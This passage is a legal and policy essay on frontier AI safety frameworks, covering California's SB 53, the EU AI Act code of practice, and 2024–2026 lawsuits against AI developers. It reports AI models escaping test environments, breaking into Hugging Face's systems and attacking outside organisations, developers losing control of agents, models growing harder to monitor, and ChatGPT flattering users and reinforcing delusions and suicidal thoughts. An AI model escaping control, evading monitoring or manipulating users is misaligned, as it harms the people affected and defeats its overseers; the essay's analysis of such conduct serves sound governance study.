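OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stricter security requirements. An expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find compliance harder to afford. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and the rules could be useful even if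 they benefit OpenAI.

### How detailed should a framework be?

In *LabMD*, an appeals court struck down an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it was too vague. A framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards would raise a similar problem, because its text would not help a judge choose between the two sides' experts. A promise to run a named test before every release is much easier to enforce.

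Detail also has drawbacks. A test that is informative today may be useless in a year, and a company that has promised to run it must then either waste time on it or publish a change and justify it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Publishing security details can also help attackers. SB 53 allows redactions for this reason, but a company must explain them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

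In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing laws like SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the early decisions that will determine how California manages risk for years. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

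On this view, a framework needs enough detail for an outsider to test it. It should specify which capabilities the company measures, what result would cross a threshold and which safeguards would follow. Otherwise, a regulator will learn little from whether the company complied. The framework could name the risk and the decision that depends on each test's result, and leave the technical method to the report published with each model. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was about which result triggered which safeguard, so more detail on that point would have helped both sides.

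### Whether enforcement weakens the promises

Making promises binding may lead companies to promise less. Capita, the British outsourcing firm, complained that the regulator had used the company's ambitious internal target against it. A frontier developer has the same reason to be cautious, and it can comply with SB 53 by writing "we may" instead of "we will". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the act as a low floor that mainly requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

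Companies now separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones, which is the clearest sign of this caution. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations shortly before the act took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI has likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. If a company makes its most demanding promises only in a voluntary policy, it can argue that breaking them is not a breach of SB 53.

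That argument may not always succeed. The act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition also fits a typical voluntary policy fairly well, so the attorney general could argue that a company cannot escape the act by giving its policy a different title. The company would answer that the act refers to the framework it wrote and published to comply with the act. Even if the company won that point, the prohibition on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still cover its voluntary policy, subject to a good-faith defence.

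Companies were already adding escape clauses before SB 53 became law, so fear of its penalties cannot explain them, though competition can. The essay *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites clauses in early 2025 versions of Meta's framework and Anthropic's policy that cover a rival reaching a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards. Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards in that case. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

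The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that pausing alone would not help if less careful competitors continued. The promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company had already moved its legal commitments to another document, so the timing, only weeks after SB 53 took effect, does not clearly support the objection. Other revisions have strengthened commitments. In September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) nonetheless claims that developers "have backslid on safety" over the past year.

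SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the act begins to apply, so a company would have little reason to rewrite its whole safety policy to avoid one fine. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity and about a broken promise being used as evidence in a lawsuit, but both risks would exist without the act.

Enforcement therefore seems to have encouraged companies to word their legal documents carefully, but there is little evidence that it caused the major retreats. Anthropic argued that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but a company may still abandon them openly if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. To prevent this, legislators would have to set a minimum that companies cannot revise. SB 1047 would have done so indirectly, by letting a court find that a developer's promises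 were inadequate.

### Texas and Colorado on the NIST framework

Other states have also tried to give outside documents legal weight, although their laws deal mainly with harmful uses of AI and discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. This is an example of the presumption route. It resembles Ohio's defence for companies that follow a cybersecurity framework, and will be just as hard to apply in borderline cases.

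Colorado moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It named NIST's AI framework and an ISO standard as benchmarks for a company's risk management, and compliance with such a framework formed part of a defence. The legislature has since removed those references. A company can still cite the NIST framework as evidence that it acted carefully, but the statute no longer gives the framework special weight. Legislatures can thus withdraw the legal status they give to guidance, which is a risk for any company that builds its compliance programme around a named framework.

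### Federal preemption and the White House accord

Congress could override all these state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would regulate AI lightly and preempt state laws.

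An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The task force would need to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution displaces the state's rules. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general frontier AI law that would displace them. ARI (2026) proposed in August that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards of adequacy and verify compliance independently. A national law that preempted state laws without setting such standards could leave developers with fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

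The White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its "Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). According to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), the accord includes independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

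The accord could still acquire some legal effect through SB 53. Five of its signatories develop frontier models and compete with one another, so a practice they have all accepted is a plausible "industry-consensus best practice". SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company approaches such practices. It does not require the company to commit to the accord's audits, but if the company wrote them into its framework, California could penalise it for skipping them.

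### California considers setting the minimum itself

In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed to go beyond enforcing companies' own promises. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, but now called for one with a stronger role for the state. The announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

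Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker have since introduced a bill that covers part of this programme. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks better. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could use for recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent bodies would verify monthly safety reports.

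These limits resemble the EU's emission ranges more than SB 53 in that a developer could not loosen them by rewriting its framework. But the EU negotiated its ranges over years, using data from working plants. California's emergency services office would have three months each time, and would have to get much of the information it needed from the five companies it was limiting.

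## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

The EU had binding safety duties for the developers of the most capable AI models more than a year before California proposed baseline standards. These duties come from the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, and have applied since 2 August 2025. The legislators wrote them in open-ended terms and left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

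### The duties in article 55

The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities at that level if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

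The text of the duties, available in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires these providers to:

- evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including tests in which people try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

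These providers must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The AI Act's article on these duties does not specify how much mitigation is enough or which thieves an adequate defence should stop. It also relies on standardised tests, although in 2024 companies mostly designed their own.

### Three ways to show compliance

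Article 53(4) sets out how a provider can show it has met its documentation and copyright duties, and article 55(2) does the same for duties concerning systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Following a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, as it does for makers of machinery. Providers that do neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

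A code gains this status under *Article 56*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, assess whether the code covers the duties. The Commission may also approve a code by implementing act, which gives it "general validity" throughout the EU. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could lay down common rules itself, so companies that obstructed the code risked getting binding rules instead.

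The Commission and the Board have found the code adequate, but the Commission does not appear to have approved it by implementing act. Under article 53(4), providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code must show alternative means of compliance. The Commission distinguishes an adequacy assessment from approval in its explanation of a related code on labelling AI-generated content. On a strict reading, even signatories might therefore have to show alternative means. The Commission takes the more practical view that providers may rely on a code once it has been found adequate.

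### Who wrote the code

Drafting began in July 2024. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led it, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. According to the European Commission, they held three rounds of consultation and received more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments on systemic risk, and the final text has ten. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

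The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the chapter's authors, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, the paper on regulating frontier AI. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

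Companies influenced the text through workshops for providers and through their existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing. The final chapter defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models, which makes it the industry custom of a handful of competitors.

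The code, however, defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice and state of the art roughly match the lower two levels in German technology law. Under the code, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak safeguard merely by showing that its competitors are no better, which was the tug owner's argument in *The T.J. Hooper*.

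### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

For a new model, a signatory has to go through roughly these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** It describes how the company will assess and limit systemic risks, and estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk. The company must finalise it at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
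2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others.
3. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to or safer than a model already judged safe, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.
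4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares them with criteria set in its framework, adding a safety margin, and may proceed only if they pass.
5. **Add protections.** If the risks are not acceptable, the company strengthens its safeguards against misuse or theft and repeats the assessment.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** The company normally submits a report on the model by the time of release, justifying its decision. It generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.
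7. **Report serious incidents.** The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

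Some of these requirements set dates or periods that an official can check, but others are as vague as the duties they were meant to clarify. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which gives a company little help in judging whether a particular filter is good enough. They are more helpful on testing, where they suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

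### Three measures and the company practice behind them

The code's clearest borrowing from company safety policies is the capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research group that tests AI models, finds such thresholds in the policies of twelve companies. The code calls them "systemic risk tiers" and adds that they must be measurable, that there must be some for each of the four compulsory risks, and that at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. A company whose model has passed its last threshold must therefore define another before releasing it. But companies still choose how much risk to accept, as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out.

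The code also seems to influence companies' own frameworks. Google DeepMind added large-scale manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code required signatories to address that risk, though the timing does not prove that the code was the reason. METR (2025) has since published a template framework that marks which parts derive from the code, so a company can now base its own policy on the EU's requirements.

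The second measure allows a company to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. Anthropic remains a signatory to the code, although it has dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally. Unlike several company policies, the code makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. A company could try to write such an exception into its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify it to the AI Office.

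The third example, security for model weights, began with the think tank RAND rather than with the companies or the regulator. A signatory must protect its unreleased models against several kinds of attackers, including outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This closely follows a category of attacker in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Google DeepMind had also used the report in its framework, and the chapter cites it as relevant guidance. The chapter also lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, but a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

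### Who signed and what they gained

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI objected to the code's treatment of copyright and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

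The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signatories may also face more requests for information and model access because the AI Office knows less about them. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

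The Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the Act. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. In the FAQ, the Commission does not promise signatories lower fines. Article 101 of the Act requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but does not specify a reduction.

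### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

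The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty providers on 24 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two parallel tracks, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But the Act requires providers that have not signed to comply by other means with the Act's own duties, not with the code's chapters. If Mätzler is right about what the AI Office expects, the code is no longer just one of several ways to comply.

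The first serious test concerns two episodes from the summer of 2026. One was the Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's models. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office sent both companies specific questions. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, adds that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

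The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, it had not imposed a fine or found a breach.

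Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model involved was already on sale.

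The code does not resolve this, although signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission has always said that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken a commitment without breaking the law. The Act provides no penalty for breaking the code itself.

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for incident reporting, but could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, with a report due within five days. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that the AI Office depended heavily on what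 companies chose to tell it. It does not establish that OpenAI missed the deadline, which starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

### Standards and the digital omnibus

*An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* describes the code as a temporary measure until European standards for general-purpose models exist. The Commission does not appear to have published a reference to any such standard in the *Official Journal*. European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that work has run late.

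The delay contributed to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act. The regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It gave providers of general-purpose models no comparable postponement, and the official consolidated text shows no change to article 53. These providers therefore became subject to fines before anyone had written the standards that would give them a presumption of conformity.

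### Is the code voluntary in name only?

The code is arguably binding in practice. A company that refuses to sign still has to answer questions built around the code, and the suggested gap analysis requires it to explain each departure. Its staff may have to do most of the work of a signatory without the benefit of closer cooperation. Because the code is not legally binding, a developer probably could not challenge it directly in court, just as French banks could not directly challenge the European Banking Authority's guidelines.

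But companies have real alternatives to following the code as written. Meta did not sign it, and by early December 2026 the Commission had announced no penalty against Meta for that decision. xAI accepted one chapter and rejected two. Companies that follow the code may replace its listed security measures with equivalent ones, and its drafters wrote that equally safe but more efficient methods deserve recognition. A company fined for its own approach could also ask the Court of Justice to review the decision in full. The expense of an alternative matters less than it did for small machinery makers, because few small firms can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

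AI providers can choose whether to sign the code, but they will be compared with it either way. A British firm is in a similar position when its inspector expects it to match good practice or prove that its own method is as safe. How heavy this burden is for AI providers will depend on whether the AI Office accepts an alternative quite different from the code, and the Office has not yet published a decision on one.

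The code gains legal force mainly through the evidence route, and it has firmer statutory support than most guidance. The Act names the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, whereas under the GDPR an approved code is only one "element" in doing so. The code also relies partly on the promise route, since the Commission monitors whether signatories keep their commitments. For incorporation, the Commission would have to take a further step, such as adopting common rules under article 56, which it has not done.

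A company that followed a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to show that it had not. Following the code creates no such presumption. It is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission may weigh it and remain unconvinced. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, but that alone would not distinguish the code from a standard, since a presumption can also be rebutted.

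The Act also contains no presumption against a company that departs from the code, whereas British law has one against an employer that breaches an approved code of practice. A company that has not signed the code must show that its own means of compliance are adequate, but the Commission can fine a company for breaching article 55 only if it finds that the breach was intentional or negligent. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, it can use a missed report or a skipped assessment as evidence, but it must still explain why the same failure broke the Act.

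## Frontier safety frameworks in court, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. People injured by an AI system must rely on older law, mainly negligence, product liability and consumer protection statutes. Plaintiffs have brought such claims against AI developers since 2024, often citing the companies' own documents. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether breaking a frontier safety framework is negligent.

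### The chatbot injury suits

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its founders and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot. Her complaint cited reports that Google had refused to release that chatbot because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. If the reports were true, Google's refusal would be evidence that people in the industry knew of the danger before Character.AI existed. Because Garcia used Google's standards as evidence of that knowledge, she did not have to argue that they bound anyone.

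In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Judges assume at that stage that a plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what the companies had known. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

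The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone ending the conversations. They also rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. According to their amended complaint, OpenAI's instructions in 2022 were for ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but the company changed them in May 2024 so that ChatGPT would keep the conversation going.

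The Raines therefore object to the policy itself, and proving that ChatGPT followed it would not clear OpenAI. The successive versions of the policy are evidence that the company made a deliberate choice, and they show when. OpenAI denies responsibility. It points to its terms of use, which required Adam to have a parent's permission and barred him from bypassing safety measures, and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No jury appears to have decided the case.

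### What the states accuse OpenAI of promising

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while it did these things. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were "industry-leading" but that no system could be perfect.

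The suits rely on state consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Where they accuse OpenAI of deception, they use the promise route, as the Federal Trade Commission did against Eli Lilly. A state can usually win such a claim by showing that a statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which may be the hardest part of the Raines' case.

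Frontier safety frameworks do not fit well with claims that a company misled its customers. Few people choose a chatbot because of what its developer has promised about biological weapons, so OpenAI could argue that a broken promise of that kind did not influence any customer, even if the promise was too specific for a court to dismiss as sales talk, as it may do with a general assurance of safety. A parent is much more likely to rely on a page about parental controls. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its complaint opened with a screenshot of such a page, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026).

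No court appears to have ruled on the eight states' claims against OpenAI. The claims may settle before trial, since such litigation can be expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California filed the case most closely related to safety frameworks, over the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing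 control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta bases one argument on OpenAI's public promises to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, which he says were misleading because the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Elsewhere he says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which a court could treat as evidence of what the company knew. No court has ruled on these allegations.

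The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by proving a breach of another statute. California could therefore use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. It could also win without proving a breach of SB 53, by persuading the court that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive or its testing unfair.

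The penalties differ too. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But a court can count many violations when a company has repeated a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

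OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. It added that California appeared to be singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This last argument resembles the tug owner's unsuccessful one about radios. OpenAI would do better to argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such escapes reliably. Bonta would presumably reply that OpenAI could at least have watched its agents more closely or tested them without internet access.

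### The attempt to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled.

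The groups use the companies' own statements as evidence, but they begin with the companies' warnings rather than their safety frameworks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimating a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company has to disclose such risks to investors, so it cannot easily avoid creating this kind of evidence.

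The groups also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. The obvious defence is that each company has published a plan in its safety framework. The frameworks may help the defendants here if the companies can show that they followed them. Hetzscholdt argues that the groups mistake incomplete understanding of a model for an inability to control it, and points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty.

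Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as the spending was separate from the lawsuit. The companies may cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), under which judges may not call conduct unfair if the legislature has permitted it. SB 53 regulates frontier development without banning it, but *Cel-Tech* distinguishes permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it, so the companies would not necessarily win on this point.

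Even if the groups overcame these obstacles, a judge would struggle to write the order. The companies would need to know how to measure whether a new model was "more capable" than an old one, especially if it was better at mathematics and worse at writing. An appeals court could reject the order as too vague, as one did in *LabMD*.

### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for holding frontier developers liable. Much of the older scholarship on AI liability preferred other doctrines, often because it dealt with narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A single frontier model may write software, advise patients and operate a computer, and a general duty of reasonable care can cover all of these uses. Product liability fits less well where the developer has not sold anything, such as when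 it only uses a model internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack.

Negligence can be hard to prove because an outsider may be unable to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part broke. Similarly, Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people are entitled to expect. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

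He would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. Negligence law often does not compensate these injuries unless the plaintiff has also suffered physical harm.

Safety frameworks matter more under existing law than they would under the malfunction doctrine, where a plaintiff could get to a jury without finding a broken promise. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat a departure from industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on the law of nuclear energy, aviation software and health care, goes further and argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force.

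The Lawfare essay's position is the safer of the two. Hurwitz and Lu's survey found that breaking a standard is rarely enough by itself to establish liability, so a voluntary standard has legal force only in that a jury may count a breach against the company. It is also unclear how far the frameworks amount to an industry standard. Most developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities, and a developer that ran no such tests would find this hard to explain. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that the industry had agreed on a particular one.

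Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough. As in the SeaWorld and Pretty Polly cases, the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on these companies to discover what their models can do. He therefore wants regulation in advance, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks properly.

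VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reach a similar conclusion from the litigators' side. They expect company lawyers to push executives to tone down their warnings. They also say companies will probably argue in court that they spoke about the dangers often and took pains to reduce them. A framework can support that defense by recording precautions as well as fears, but only if the company took the precautions.

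### Can juries judge fast-moving practice?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, is among those who doubt that a jury should decide what reasonable AI development required. A trial may take place several years after the events, when developers may have replaced both the model and the test in dispute. Jurors without technical training would have to imagine what engineers knew at the time, while looking at someone the model had hurt. Different juries could also judge the same practice differently. In a 2025 paper on private governance, Ball proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over users' misuse if they chose to meet standards set by government-licensed private bodies.

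These worries apply to all technical negligence cases, but the pace of AI development makes them more serious. Employers in the British noise case followed the same 90-decibel limit for almost two decades, while a frontier developer may revise its testing methods several times in one year.

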